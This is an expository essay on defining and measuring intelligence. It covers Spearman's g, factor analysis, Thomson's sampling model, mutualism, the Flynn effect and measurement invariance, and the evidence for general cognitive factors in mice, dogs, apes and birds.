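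Chen compares six definitions by these standards: IQ scores, complex problem-solving, gaining rewards, adapting to an environment, learning efficiently and predicting. Prediction does best, but its one serious gap is that it doesn't explain how predictions lead to useful behaviour. A weather model may predict a storm better than any bird can, but unlike the bird, it can't use the prediction to take shelter. Chen therefore defines intelligence as the ability both to predict the future accurately and to benefit from those predictions.

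This repair is sensible, but any single score for two abilities needs a rule for trading one off against the other, as a single score for word puzzles and mazes did. Chen's verdict is also a judgment about definitions, not a measurement. As Chen says, whether a concept is fruitful only becomes clear later, from the scientific theories that come to use it.

Carnap found that people used the word "probability" to mean both the degree to which evidence supports a claim and how often something happens in the long run. He thought that no broader concept covered both, so he gave them separate names. "Intelligence" may be a similar case. A language model that can no longer learn may be very skilled, while an infant has little skill but learns quickly. Legg and Hutter's formula mixes skill and learning, because an agent can earn rewards either by already knowing what to do or by finding out fast.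 Measuring skill and learning separately would give more information about both the model and the infant than a single number would.

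## Correlations between people's test scores

Legg and Hutter started from a definition of intelligence and derived a score from it. Psychologists mostly began with test scores instead. They gave people many different tests, found that those who did well on one tended to do well on the others, and then argued for more than a century about why.

### Spearman's finding

In *General Intelligence* (1904), the English psychologist Charles Spearman compared children's intelligence with their ability to tell apart similar sounds, lights and weights. He tested 24 children at a village school on all three senses, and three people each ranked them for cleverness in class or common sense outside it. All nine correlations between a sense and a ranking were positive, with an average of 0.38. If the senses had nothing to do with intelligence, about half of the correlations should have been negative.

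Spearman also studied 33 boys at a preparatory school, using their examination results. He reported these correlations among four school subjects, pitch (the ability to tell two notes apart) and musical talent. The pitch figures cover only the boys who took music lessons.

| | French | English | Mathematics | Pitch | Music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classics | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
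| French | | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| English | | | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Mathematics | | | | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Pitch | | | | | 0.40 |

Every number is positive, so a boy who did well in French also tended to do well in mathematics and to have a good ear. Within a population, scores on different mental tests all correlate positively, a pattern psychologists call the *positive manifold*. Researchers have since found it in many populations and with very different tests.

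Spearman noticed that the correlations almost always get smaller towards the right and the bottom of the table. He explained this by supposing that every subject draws on one general ability, some subjects more than others, and also on a specific ability of its own. The correlation between two subjects is then the product of their correlations with the general ability. If so, splitting any four subjects into two pairs and multiplying the pairs' correlations should give the same result, apart from error, however the subjects are paired, because the result is always the product of the four subjects' correlations with the general ability. Pairing Classics with English and French with music gives 0.78 × 0.57, or 0.44. Pairing Classics with music and French with English gives 0.63 × 0.67, or 0.42.

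He drew bolder conclusions than data from 57 children could support. After correcting for errors of measurement, he decided that whatever the intellectual subjects had in common was identical to whatever the senses had in common. Two of his corrected correlations were 1.01 and 1.04, although a correlation can't exceed 1. He averaged them with the results of a second formula and got 1.00. He also thought that a few minutes with a monochord, a one-stringed instrument, measured a child's general intelligence almost as well as the child's place in the arithmetic class.

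His own data also showed that similar subjects share something beyond general ability. The common element in two Latin papers correlated at only 0.86 with the common element in two French papers. Larger studies later contradicted the theory that one general ability accounts for all the correlations, so psychologists added factors for groups of similar tests and kept the general one, *g*.

### From a table of correlations to g

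Suppose that four tests all correlate with one another at 0.5. A researcher rescales the scores so that each test has a variance of 1 (variance is the average squared distance from the mean), which makes the total variance 4. The first *principal component* is the weighted sum of the four scores that varies most between people. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, because otherwise bigger weights would always increase the variance. Since every pair of tests has the same correlation, the best weights are all equal to 1/2.

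The individual tests contribute 4 × 1/4 = 1 to the variance of this sum. Each of the six pairs adds twice the product of its two weights and its correlation, for a total of 6 × 2 × 1/4 × 0.5 = 1.5. The sum's variance is therefore 2.5, which is the component's *eigenvalue*. The four tests have a total variance of 4, so a single number per person captures 62.5 percent of the variation in their scores. The other three components account for 12.5 percent each. If the tests were uncorrelated, each of the four components would account for 25 percent.

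*Factor analysis* in the strict sense models only the correlations between tests and leaves out the variance peculiar to each test. In this example one factor is enough. It correlates with every test at about 0.71, because 0.71 × 0.71 gives the correlation of 0.5 between any two tests. The correlation between a test and a factor is the test's *loading*, and its square is the share of the test's variance that the factor accounts for, here 50 percent. The same table therefore yields 62.5 percent by one method and 50 percent by the other, which is one reason published figures differ. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) gives 40 to 60 percent as typical for the first component in people. *g, a Statistical Myth* (Shalizi, 2007) puts the usual share for *g* at around a third.

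A researcher can calculate a person's score on a component exactly but can only estimate their score on a factor like Spearman's. Four tests give four scores per person, but the theory has five unknowns: the general ability and one specific ability for each test.

### Broad and narrow abilities

The most widely used description of human abilities is Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. *From Checklists to Clusters* (2025) summarises the theory as having three levels. The bottom level contains dozens of narrow abilities, such as associative memory. The middle level contains about 16 broad ones, including working memory, processing speed and fluid reasoning, which is the ability to work out unfamiliar problems. The top level is *g*. Psychologists derive this kind of hierarchy by factor-analysing test scores and then factor-analysing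 the resulting factors, which also correlate with one another.

Fluid reasoning usually has one of the strongest correlations with *g*, while processing speed has a weaker one. *Is Psychometric g a Myth?*, by the pseudonymous blogger Dalliard, describes Carroll's analysis of 29 tests from the 1989 Woodcock-Johnson battery. Their loadings on *g* ranged from 0.28, for recognising obscured pictures, to 0.78, for practical mathematics problems. *g* accounted for 59 percent of the variance that the tests shared, and nine narrower factors accounted for the rest.

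Two people with the same *g* can still have very different strengths under this hierarchy. The hierarchy also doesn't establish what *g* is. Shalizi imagines three skills (verbal, spatial and problem-solving) that depend on separate parts of the brain and separate genes, and that people can train separately. The skills could still correlate, because poor nutrition, disease and stress hold back all three, while a good school improves them. In that case, *g* would be something like the quality of a child's upbringing.

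### Thomson's model

In work he began in 1914, the psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that *g* could appear without any general ability. Suppose the mind has 1,000 small processes, and how good a person is at one is unrelated to how good they are at any other. Each test uses a random 500 of them, and the score is their sum, so any two tests share about 250 processes. If every process has a variance of 1, each test has a variance of 500, and the covariance between two tests is about 250. Their correlation is therefore about 250/500, or 0.5.

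Four such tests would therefore produce the same table as the earlier example, with an eigenvalue of 2.5 and 62.5 percent of the variance. With ten tests, only about one of the thousand processes would be used in all ten, yet any two tests would still correlate at about 0.5. Thomson fixed the number of processes per test, but Shalizi points out in his notes on *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* (2010) that giving each process a fixed chance of being used in a test gives much the same result when there are many processes.

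The model also reproduces the pattern that impressed Spearman. If one test uses a share *p* of the processes and another uses a share *q*, their expected correlation is √*p* × √*q*, which is a product of two numbers, one for each test, as in Spearman's theory. For example, a test that uses 81 percent of the processes and a test that uses 25 percent should correlate at 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.45.

Shalizi simulated a version with 11 tests, 2,766 independent abilities and 1,000 imaginary people. A single factor accounted for 48 percent of the variance, and the data passed a standard test for having only one factor. The average over a thousand repetitions was lower, at 29 percent, but that would still be a respectable result in a real study.

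Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of g's*, defends Spearman by arguing that Thomson assumed the general ability he claimed to do without, since every process in his model can add points to any test and is therefore already a small piece of general ability. Dalliard similarly compares *g* to height, a sum of the lengths of many bones but still a dimension on which people differ. These are good reasons to accept *g* as a total. Anyone looking for the cause of the correlations still needs to know whether there is one capacity or a thousand unrelated ones, because improving a single shared capacity would raise every score, while improving one of a thousand would hardly change any.

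### Mutualism and process overlap

Van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues offered another explanation in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (2006). They compare the mind to a lake. Some lakes have cleaner water, more plants and more kinds of fish than others, and these measures may all correlate because each helps the others, without any hidden "lake factor". In the same way, a child with a better short-term memory finds it easier to develop good strategies, and good strategies make the memory more efficient. This theory is called *mutualism*, and its equation for the growth of an ability *x*ᵢ is:

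d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = *a*ᵢ*x*ᵢ(1 − *x*ᵢ/*K*ᵢ) + *a*ᵢ Σ *M*ᵢⱼ*x*ⱼ*x*ᵢ/*K*ᵢ

The first term describes growth that is fast at first and then levels off at a limit *K*ᵢ, where *a*ᵢ sets the speed. The second term adds the help from every other ability, where *M*ᵢⱼ is how much ability *j* helps ability *i*. Growth stops when *x*ᵢ equals *K*ᵢ plus the sum of *M*ᵢⱼ*x*ⱼ.

If two abilities help each other with a strength of 0.5, and Ann has a limit of 10 for both, both grow to 20. Ben has limits of 16 and 10, and his abilities grow to 28 and 24. Ben's second ability ends up higher than Ann's, despite having the same limit, because his stronger first ability helped it more. Limits that are uncorrelated across people therefore still produce correlated abilities. With four abilities and equally variable limits, help of only about 0.16 between each pair makes every correlation 0.5, which produces the same table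 for the third time.

Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway published *process overlap theory* in 2016. It resembles Thomson's model, but *Modern Assessments of Intelligence Must Be Fair and Equitable* explains that tests use some general-purpose processes much more often than specialised ones. A verbal analogy and a spatial puzzle, for instance, both require people to hold several things in mind and ignore distractions, but each also requires skills of its own. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* stresses that in this theory no single process is necessary for every test item, so there is no general ability.

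### Evidence that could separate the explanations

More correlations from a single round of testing can't show which of these theories is right, so other kinds of evidence are more useful. In *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017) point out that a mutualism model in which all abilities help each other equally implies exactly the same correlations as a one-factor model with equal loadings. In *Realism and Uncertainty of Unobservable Common Causes in Factor Analysis*, Johnson (2014) treats this as an example of the general problem in science that the same evidence can fit several theories.

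Supporters of a single cause of these correlations have proposed mental energy, processing speed, working memory, brain size and the efficiency of nerve cells, but psychologists have not accepted any of these as *the* cause. Tredoux gives the correlation between brain size and intelligence in adults as about 0.4, which corresponds to 16 percent of the variance. Working memory correlates strongly with *g*, but process overlap theory also predicts that.

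The psychologists Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck collected evidence against Thomson's model. Repeating digits forwards and backwards should use many of the same processes, but these tests correlate only modestly, while vocabulary correlates more highly with arranging patterned blocks. Brain damage can also destroy one ability and spare another that normally correlates with it. Jensen's picture of *g* allows for this, just as two electric motors that share a battery slow down together as it runs flat, but a fault in one doesn't affect the other. Van der Maas and colleagues (2017) doubt that all these findings are robust, and process overlap theory can explain some of them by treating certain processes as more important than others. As Shalizi admits, Thomson's model also produces data that fit a single factor too well, whereas data from real intelligence tests need several factors.

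According to mutualism, abilities start out unrelated and become correlated by helping each other develop, so *g* should be weak in small children and get stronger as they grow. Gignac (2013), in *Dynamic mutualism versus g factor theory*, examined data from 5,200 people aged two and a half to 90. *g* became only slightly stronger up to about the age of ten, and much or all of the increase came from differences in the number of subtests that each age group took. Gignac concluded that the data did not confirm mutualism, but noted important limitations. Van der Maas and Kan later published a rebuttal.

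In *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence* (2017), Kievit, Lindenberger and colleagues gave 785 people aged 14 to 25 a vocabulary test and a test of completing visual patterns, and retested 566 of them about a year and a half later. They compared three models of how the scores changed. In the first, both scores rose only because *g* rose. In the second, which comes from Cattell, reasoning helped vocabulary but not the reverse. In the third, each helped the other.

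The third model fitted by far the best. People who began with larger vocabularies improved more at the patterns, and people who began better at the patterns gained more vocabulary. This is evidence against the simple version of *g* theory in the comparison. But average scores rose by only about half a point on each test, and the study had just two tests and two rounds. A good school might also have given some people a large vocabulary before the first round and better reasoning after it, without either skill helping the other. An experiment that improved only vocabulary and then tested for gains in reasoning would be more convincing. Training studies have mostly found little transfer to distant skills, which counts against strong versions of mutualism, although mutualism also works with weak links between only some abilities.

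No theory of why test scores correlate is generally accepted. Van der Maas and colleagues (2017) think that a common cause, sampling and mutual help may all play a part. In 2026 Krakauer still described a causal *g* as only "a theoretical possibility", whereas *g* as a statistic is well established.

### How much g is worth

Shalizi argues that even the statistic is less impressive than it looks. When all the correlations in a table are positive, a theorem of algebra guarantees that every test has a positive weight on the largest component. He generated random tables of positive correlations for five imaginary tests, and a single factor accounted for 47 percent of the variance on average. He applied the same methods to ten facts about models of cars, such as length, weight, price and horsepower, and the leading component was roughly the size of the car. This component summarizes the data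 but doesn't explain why heavy cars have powerful engines. Shalizi also thinks intelligence tests correlate because psychologists design them to and reject those that don't.

A commenter in a LessWrong discussion, *g, a statistical myth*, objected that using random tables of *positive* correlations means assuming what needs explaining. Dalliard's reply to the charge about test design is stronger. Several psychologists built tests to measure separate abilities and found a general factor anyway. The makers of the 1989 Woodcock-Johnson battery considered *g* a statistical artefact, but all its tests correlated positively. In a Minnesota study of twins raised apart, the twins and many of their relatives took 42 tests from three batteries by different makers, and all 861 correlations were positive. The developmental psychologist Jean Piaget designed tasks to study the stages that all children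 go through, not to rank them, and these tasks also have a general factor that correlates with IQ.

Test scores can appear uncorrelated because of who was tested. J. P. Guilford reported that up to a quarter of his correlations between tests were indistinguishable from zero, but he had tested mostly university students. University admission had already excluded many low scorers, which shrinks correlations. A later analysis that corrected for this and similar problems found that all the correlations were positive.

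According to Krakauer, *g* factors from independently constructed batteries correlate above 0.95, so they rank people in nearly the same order. This is evidence against Shalizi's claim that different batteries would yield different factors, which would match only by luck. Dalliard considers it a problem for Thomson's model too, but the arithmetic suggests otherwise. If every pair of tests correlates at 0.5, the totals of two batteries with *n* tests each correlate at *n*/(*n* + 1), whatever makes the tests correlate. That is 0.80 for batteries of four tests and 0.95 for batteries of 20. In Thomson's model, this happens because each battery draws on a large random sample of small processes, and large random samples resemble each other. So the high correlations are good evidence that *g* doesn't depend on the choice of tests, but only weak evidence for a single cause.

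The other main argument for *g* is that it predicts important outcomes. Dalliard cites a very large British study by Ian Deary and colleagues (2007), who compared *g* at age 11 with school examination results about five years later. *g* accounted for 59 percent of the variance in mathematics (a correlation of 0.77) and 40 to 50 percent in English and foreign languages. Even in art and design it accounted for 18 percent (a correlation of 0.42). Verbal ability explained only about 2 percent more on average beyond *g*.

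Estimates for work are lower and less certain. In an influential 1998 review, Frank Schmidt and John Hunter put the correlation between general mental ability and job performance at 0.51. Paul Sackett and colleagues argued in 2022 that earlier reviewers had overcorrected for employers hiring only some applicants, and estimated the correlation at 0.31. A correlation of that size explains about 10 percent of the variance in job performance, which is still useful to an employer who hires thousands of people.

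Prediction is a good reason to use the tests, and it gives IQ scores the sort of support that Cronbach and Meehl wanted for any measure. But a score can predict well without reflecting a single cause. Shalizi suggests that adding physical fitness and good looks to an IQ score might predict success in life even better, though nobody would take the total for one underlying trait. Showing that *g* is partly inherited doesn't show that it is a single trait either. Height and the level of fat in the blood are both heritable, so their sum is heritable too, even though it is meaningless.

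### The same score in two generations

For much of the twentieth century, average scores on intelligence tests rose by roughly three IQ points per decade in many countries. This is called the *Flynn effect*, after James Flynn, the political scientist who documented it. Ordinary IQ scores don't show the rise because test publishers keep resetting the average to 100. At three points per decade, an average person from 1930 would score about 79 by the standards of 2000. Yet many people in 1930 plainly coped with everyday life better than such scores would imply.

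Flynn thought people had learned to apply scientific categories to the world. A modern child asked what dogs and rabbits have in common is likely to answer that both are mammals, which gets full marks. Someone in 1900 might have answered that you use dogs to hunt rabbits. That person knew as much about the animals but had a different idea of what mattered.

The two generations' scores are comparable only if the tests have measurement invariance, meaning that a given score indicates the same ability in both. Suppose that grandparents' scores on a test of similarities average 10 + 2 × ability, while their grandchildren's average 16 + 2 × ability because schools now teach children to classify things. A score of 20 then indicates an ability of 5 in a grandparent and 2 in a grandchild. Adding six points to every grandchild's score doesn't change the correlations between the grandchildren's scores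 on different tests, so a psychologist who analysed each generation separately could find the same *g* in both, with the same loadings, and miss the problem.

To detect it, researchers fit one model to both groups. They first require each test to have the same loading in both groups (the 2 in the example), then also the same starting point (the 10 or the 16), and check how much worse the model fits. If a rise in ability explains the higher scores, each test should gain in proportion to its loading. Kievit and colleagues ran this check on their two rounds of testing. The fit got only slightly worse, so they could treat changes over a year and a half as changes in the same thing.

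Tests have done less well on this check over longer periods. In 2004 Jelte Wicherts and colleagues applied it to five sets of data on the Flynn effect, from Dutch adults, Dutch high-school students, Dutch children, Danish conscripts and Estonian children. They concluded that the gains in scores were not simply increases in the abilities the tests were supposed to measure. Some of the gains may still reflect greater ability, but a person today and a person from two generations ago with the same number of right answers do not necessarily have the same ability, even if they come from the same country and took the same test.

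A test can predict equally well in two groups without measuring the trait in the same way in both, a property called measurement invariance. Suppose a test is unbiased but imperfect, and one group has more of the trait. A high score in the other group is then more likely to be partly luck, so two people with the same score, one from each group, should go on to do slightly differently on average. Shalizi, drawing on work by the psychometrician Roger Millsap, explains that a test that gives identical predictions for two groups with different abilities is therefore probably measuring them differently.

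This limits what *g* can contribute to a comparison across species or with machines. *g* summarises how the members of one population differ from each other, so a population whose members all had the same high scores would have no *g*. Researchers report general factors in people, mice and sets of AI models, but each factor describes differences within one group, relative to that group's own average. These factors therefore don't provide a common scale for comparing a person with a mouse or an AI model.

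## Correlations between test scores within an animal species

Some mice learn a maze faster than others. If the same mice also learn faster which smell marks food and which places to avoid, mice have a positive manifold too. Researchers looked for one in rats, mice and chicks in the 1930s and 1940s, but they mostly used mazes, so they couldn't distinguish general ability from a talent for mazes. Interest then lapsed for about half a century, until the late 1990s, according to *The evolution of general intelligence* (Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik, 2017).

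### Building a test battery

A *battery* is a set of different tests that the same individuals take. Mice can't follow verbal instructions, so each task has to motivate them, for example with food or escape from water. A good battery varies these motivations, along with the senses and movements the tasks require. Otherwise a hungry mouse or a strong swimmer would have an advantage in every task.

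*Dopamine D1 receptor density in the mPFC responds to cognitive demands* describes a typical procedure with 98 male mice from a genetically varied stock. Inbred mice are almost identical genetically, which leaves fewer differences to correlate. An experimenter held each mouse for 90 seconds a day, five days a week, for two weeks, to reduce differences in how much handling stressed them. Every mouse then took four tests in the same order, with three days of rest between tests: learning a maze of alleys, finding a platform hidden under water, using smells to locate food, and learning to avoid a place where something unpleasant had happened. Before the tests with food rewards, the mice could eat for only 90 minutes a day.

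### Hunger, fear, activity and experience with people

Even a well-designed test battery can produce correlations that have nothing to do with intelligence. Suppose five tasks draw on five unrelated skills, but the mice work for food in all of them and hunger accounts for 20 percent of the variance in each score. Any two scores will then correlate at 0.2, and the first principal component will account for 36 percent of the total variance, even though no mouse is a better learner in general than any other.

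Fear could have the same effect, because a frightened animal may freeze in any apparatus. A more active animal may find the reward sooner in every task. Experience with people matters too, especially for primates that work face to face with an experimenter. *An Integrative Approach to the Study of Cognitive Abilities* tested 17 monkeys. Those that scored low on a test of confidence or refused to work with the experimenters also did worst on the tool tasks, though they may have understood tools well.

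Motivation can also change what a single score means. *Tit wit* (2025) compared how wild and captive-reared tits escaped from a cage past a transparent barrier. The captive-reared birds took longer but made fewer errors. They may have had time to notice the barrier because they were used to cages and in less of a hurry. Which group ranks higher therefore depends on whether a researcher scores speed or errors.

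### Mice

In 2003, the psychologist Louis Matzel and colleagues tested 56 mice on five tasks, which *The causes of variation in learning and behavior* lists as fear conditioning, passive avoidance, finding a path, telling odours apart and navigating by landmarks. All the scores correlated positively, and one factor explained 38 percent of the differences between the mice. If the tasks were unrelated, the same analysis would still produce a factor explaining 20 percent in a huge sample and nearly 30 percent in a sample of 56, because it also picks up chance correlations. The result is therefore above chance, but by less than it may appear.

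Michael Galsworthy and colleagues found a similar result with different tasks, including a puzzle and an obstacle that the mice had to burrow past. In 2002 they gave six tasks to 40 mice, and one factor explained 31 percent of the variance and was independent of anxiety. In 2005 they reported on a larger sample that included 167 siblings, and the factor explained 23 to 41 percent. Siblings' scores on the factor correlated at about 0.2. Siblings share half their genes on average, so doubling this correlation gives a heritability of about 40 percent. This is an upper limit because siblings also share a mother and an early environment.

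Other mouse studies gave less clear results. In 2003, Charles Locurto and colleagues found no general factor in 60 mice, and the first factor explained only 19.4 percent of the variance. In 2006 they found one, but only after removing the measures of activity and stress from the analysis.

Matzel's group did the most to test whether something other than learning ability made the scores correlate. In 2006 they measured 43 mice on 21 further traits, such as running speed, balance, grip strength and stress hormones. The general factor was largely unrelated to fear, general activity or physical fitness, but mice that explored more scored higher on it. Bold mice may have scored higher simply because they found more rewards. To test this, the researchers gave mice an anti-anxiety drug, which made them explore more but did not improve their learning. Exposing young mice to many new places had the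 same effect.

These experiments are more informative than further correlations because researchers changed the suspected cause and looked for an effect. The results make it unlikely that boldness explains the mouse factor, but they don't rule out every alternative. For instance, a mouse's general health might affect its learning without affecting its grip or running speed.

Later work found that mice with higher scores on the general factor also had better selective attention and could hold more in working memory. They did better on a test of reasoning by exclusion too, in which they had to infer what a new item meant by ruling out the items they already knew. In a 2010 experiment with 29 mice, training working memory raised scores on the general factor, mainly by improving attention.

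### Dogs and apes

Arden and Adams (2016), in *A general intelligence factor in dogs*, tested 68 border collies. The dogs had to find their way around barriers in four arrangements, follow a person's pointing and choose the larger of two amounts of food. The best-fitting model had separate factors for speed around the barriers, speed of choosing and accuracy of choosing, with a general factor above them that explained 17 percent of the variation. Some of that shared variation could reflect differences in motivation rather than ability.

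Two studies gave chimpanzees nearly the same battery of tests but disagreed on whether the scores showed a general factor. Esther Herrmann and colleagues (2010) analysed the scores of 106 chimpanzees and 105 two-year-old children on 15 tasks, such as tracking hidden food, comparing quantities and following someone's gaze. They found two factors in the chimpanzees, one for spatial tasks and one for a mixture of physical and social tasks, and no general factor above them. William Hopkins and colleagues (2014) gave 13 tasks to 99 chimpanzees and found a general factor. They estimated its heritability at 53 percent, and the results held up when 86 of the animals took the tests again two years later.

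Researchers disagree partly because they use different statistical methods. Suppose two spatial tasks correlate at 0.6, as do two social tasks, and every spatial task correlates with every social task at 0.3. The first component is then an equally weighted sum of all four tasks and captures 55 percent of the variance. The second contrasts the spatial tasks with the social ones and captures 25 percent. But a researcher may *rotate* the components, which divides the same 80 percent into a mostly spatial component and a mostly social one with 40 percent each. The general component then disappears, although the data are the same. Burkart and colleagues point out that Hopkins's data had a general factor before rotation and seemed to lack one after it. Herrmann's team used a different method, which requires researchers to decide in advance which tasks belong together.

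Herrmann's analysis found no general factor in the children either. Since people's scores on different cognitive tests do correlate positively, the analysis may have been unable to detect a general factor in either species, perhaps because scores on some tasks hardly varied. This makes it weaker evidence against a general factor in chimpanzees. However, the tasks' loadings on Hopkins's factor ranged from 0.05 to 0.61, so the factor accounted for about 37 percent of the variance in one task and almost none in another.

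More recent ape studies have paid more attention to whether the tests give consistent results. Bohn, Eckert and colleagues (2023), in *Great ape cognition is structured by stable cognitive abilities*, tested apes repeatedly on five tasks and found four of them reliable. Bohn, Völter and colleagues (2026), in *Individual Differences in Great Ape Cognition Across Time and Domains*, gave six tasks to 48 bonobos, chimpanzees, gorillas and orangutans in ten sessions over a year and a half, and added the same apes' scores from other studies. Scores on the non-social tasks had substantial positive correlations with each other. Scores on the social tasks correlated neither with those nor with each other, so these apes showed no general factor across all the tasks and no separate "social intelligence".

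Stable differences between individual apes predicted their scores better than temporary circumstances did, so hunger on the day of a test is unlikely to explain the correlations. But according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Like Humans, Great Apes Think Differently From Each Other*, an ape's previous experience with research was one of the strong predictors. Familiarity with testing lasts for years and could still produce correlations between scores on the non-social tasks.

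### Birds

Wild birds are useful to test because they grew up in the conditions their species evolved in, but researchers can rarely test many of them. Rachael Shaw and colleagues (2015) gave 16 wild New Zealand robins six tasks, including telling colours and shapes apart, remembering a location and resisting an impulse. The first component explained 34 percent of the variance. With only 16 birds, chance correlations between six unrelated tasks would produce a first component that explains roughly a third, so this result is almost no evidence for a general factor, even though it resembles the figures for mice. The share rose to 45 percent when the researchers left out a motor task and the birds that preferred a particular colour, but leaving out birds made the sample even smaller.

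The first component can also explain a large share of the variance because there are few tasks. *General cognitive performance declines with female age* gave three tasks to 38 pied babblers, a southern African bird, and the first component explained 59.5 percent of the variance. The correlation between learning which colour hid food and relearning after the colours switched was strong, at 0.65. The other two correlations were 0.29 and 0.14, and neither was statistically significant. Much of this "general" component therefore reflects two closely related tasks. *Cognitive performance is linked to survival in free-living African striped mice* describes a general factor as one that explains more than 30 percent of the variance, but with three tasks the first component explains at least 33 percent even if the tasks are uncorrelated.

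*Heritability and correlations among learning and inhibitory control traits* shows more clearly that a first component can explain a sizeable share of the variance even when test scores barely correlate. The first component of pheasants' scores on four tasks explained 35 percent of the variance, but two of the six correlations between tasks were negative and the average correlation was only 0.03.

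In Australian magpies, as in apes, scores on a social task grouped separately from scores on physical tasks. Blackburn, Ashton and colleagues (2024) compared wild magpies' performance on both kinds of task in *Investigating the relationship between physical cognitive tasks and a social cognitive task*. *Extragroup interactions are not related to cognitive performance in a group-living passerine* (2026) reports that, in this earlier work, learning an association, remembering a location and comparing quantities all loaded on the first component, while remembering a location by watching another bird loaded on a second. One social task can't establish a separate social ability, but batteries without any social tasks may make animal intelligence look more general than it is.

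The choice of tasks also affects the results in pigeons. *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)* (Flaim and Blaisdell, 2024) found two components when the analysis included a reaction-time task and a single *g*-like component when it did not.

### The average correlation across studies

The correlations themselves are a better guide than the share of variance, which depends on the number of tasks and animals. Poirier, Kozlovsky and colleagues (2020), in *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?*, combined 555 correlations between pairs of cognitive measures from earlier studies. The average was 0.185, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.087 to 0.287. They concluded that support for general intelligence in animals is relatively weak.

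A correlation of 0.185 means that scores on one task account for about 3 percent of the variance in scores on another. If scores follow a bell curve, the animal that does better on one of two tasks will also do better on the other about 56 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for unrelated tasks and 67 percent for tasks that correlate at 0.5. Even when correlations are this weak, the first principal component can explain a share of the variance that looks impressive.

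| Number of tasks | First component if all correlations are 0 | If all are 0.185 | If all are 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33% | 46% | 67% |
| 5 | 20% | 35% | 60% |
| 10 | 10% | 27% | 55% |

In people, the first component usually explains 40 to 60 percent of the variance in test scores. With ten tasks, this requires an average correlation between about 0.33 and 0.56. So if the first component explains around 40 percent in both mice and people, but the mice took five tasks and the people took ten or more, the people's scores are more strongly correlated.

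The true correlation between animals' abilities could be higher than 0.185, because unreliable tests lower the correlations between scores. If half the variance in each score is due to chance, abilities that correlate at 0.37 will produce scores that correlate at 0.185. Many animal tests are probably this noisy. In *A single factor explanation for associative learning performance on colour discrimination problems*, pheasants' scores correlated only weakly even across several nearly identical colour-learning tests. Völter, Tinklenberg and colleagues compared different tests of inhibitory control, the ability to hold back an impulse, and found no clear sign that the tests measure a common ability.

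The true relationship could also be weaker, because hunger, fear and familiarity with people raise correlations. In the earlier example, hunger alone produced correlations of 0.2, slightly more than Poirier's average. We can't tell how large these two errors are from the average alone, so it isn't enough to determine how general animal ability is. It does show that existing batteries rank individuals poorly. If every correlation is 0.185, the total scores from two batteries of six tasks will correlate at only 0.58, so an animal near the top on one could easily be near the middle on the other. In humans, *g* factors from different batteries correlate above 0.95.

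Poirier and colleagues also object to relying on principal components at all. They analysed the traits together in related animals, without first reducing them to one score, and found genetic associations between traits that a single score would have hidden.

### The case for general intelligence in animals

Burkart and colleagues wrote before Poirier's meta-analysis and interpreted the evidence more favourably. They distinguish *psychometric* intelligence, a factor derived statistically from test scores, from *general* intelligence, meaning reasoning and flexible behaviour. Finding the factor doesn't prove general intelligence, but they argue that the rodent factor also passes further tests: it correlates with attention, working memory and reasoning, is partly heritable, is related to brain size in rats, and isn't explained by fear or physical fitness. They consider the evidence in primates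 promising but much less well tested.

Burkart and colleagues also give reasons why studies might miss a general ability that exists. One is small samples. Another is that a skill an animal has learned through general ability can become automatic, as mental arithmetic does in people. Two equally able chimpanzees might practise different skills, one becoming good with tools and the other at finding hidden food, so that their scores look like separate built-in talents. This is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test, because both even and uneven scores can be taken as signs of general ability. They suggest checking whether skills differ between genetically similar groups with different experience, because built-in talents shouldn't.

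In one of the 28 commentaries published with the article, *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution*, Shuker, Barrett and colleagues (2017) argued that the article confuses how minds work with how scores vary. They say *g* is a statistical abstraction, not a cognitive trait. Separate mechanisms can produce correlated scores, as in Shalizi's example of poor nutrition, while an all-purpose learning mechanism that worked equally well in every mouse would produce no correlation.

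Arden and Zietsch (2017) put a similar objection in their title, *An all-positive correlation matrix is not evidence of domain-general intelligence*. Arden had reported the general factor in border collies a year earlier, so one can accept such factors in animals and still doubt what they mean. A 2024 study of dogs, *Age-related effects on a hierarchical structure of canine cognition*, also found a common factor but called it only a statistical construct until other evidence supports calling it *g*. Another commentary, *“Birdbrains” should not be ignored in studying the evolution of g*, criticized Burkart and colleagues for relying too heavily on mammals.

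Shuker and colleagues are right about what correlations can prove, but their objection is weaker against the experiments on mice. When training improves several kinds of learning by improving attention, that is evidence of a shared process. No comparable set of experiments exists for dogs, apes or wild birds.

### Whether mice and people have the same factor

*A Dopaminergic Gene Cluster in the Prefrontal Cortex Predicts Performance*, from Matzel's group, describes the learning factor in mice as "structurally analogous" to general intelligence in people. That structure is a pattern of positive correlations, which very different causes can produce, as Thomson's model and the theory of mutualism show for people. *Possible evidence for the Law of General Intelligence in honeybees (Apis mellifera)* proposes a general factor for bees, based on three learning tasks. A bee that learns quickly and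 a person who scores well on vocabulary and arithmetic may have nothing in common except being above average for their species.

There are reasons to expect the mouse and human general factors to differ. Mouse test batteries mostly measure how fast an animal learns from reward and punishment, while human batteries mostly measure how many problems a person can solve. *Intra-individual variation in performance on novel variants of similar tasks* mentions a proposal that animals rely more on learning simple associations in such tests, and people more on working out rules. The two factors may also respond differently to training. Working-memory training raised the mouse factor, but training in people has mostly shown little transfer to distant skills.

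Herrmann's study allows the most direct comparison because the chimpanzees and the children did the same tasks. Measurement invariance requires, as a first step, that the tasks group together in the same way in both populations, and they didn't. Social tasks formed a separate factor in the children but were mixed with physical tasks in the chimpanzees. A total score on that battery would therefore combine different things in the two species. Mice and people have no common battery, so the same check can't be made for them.

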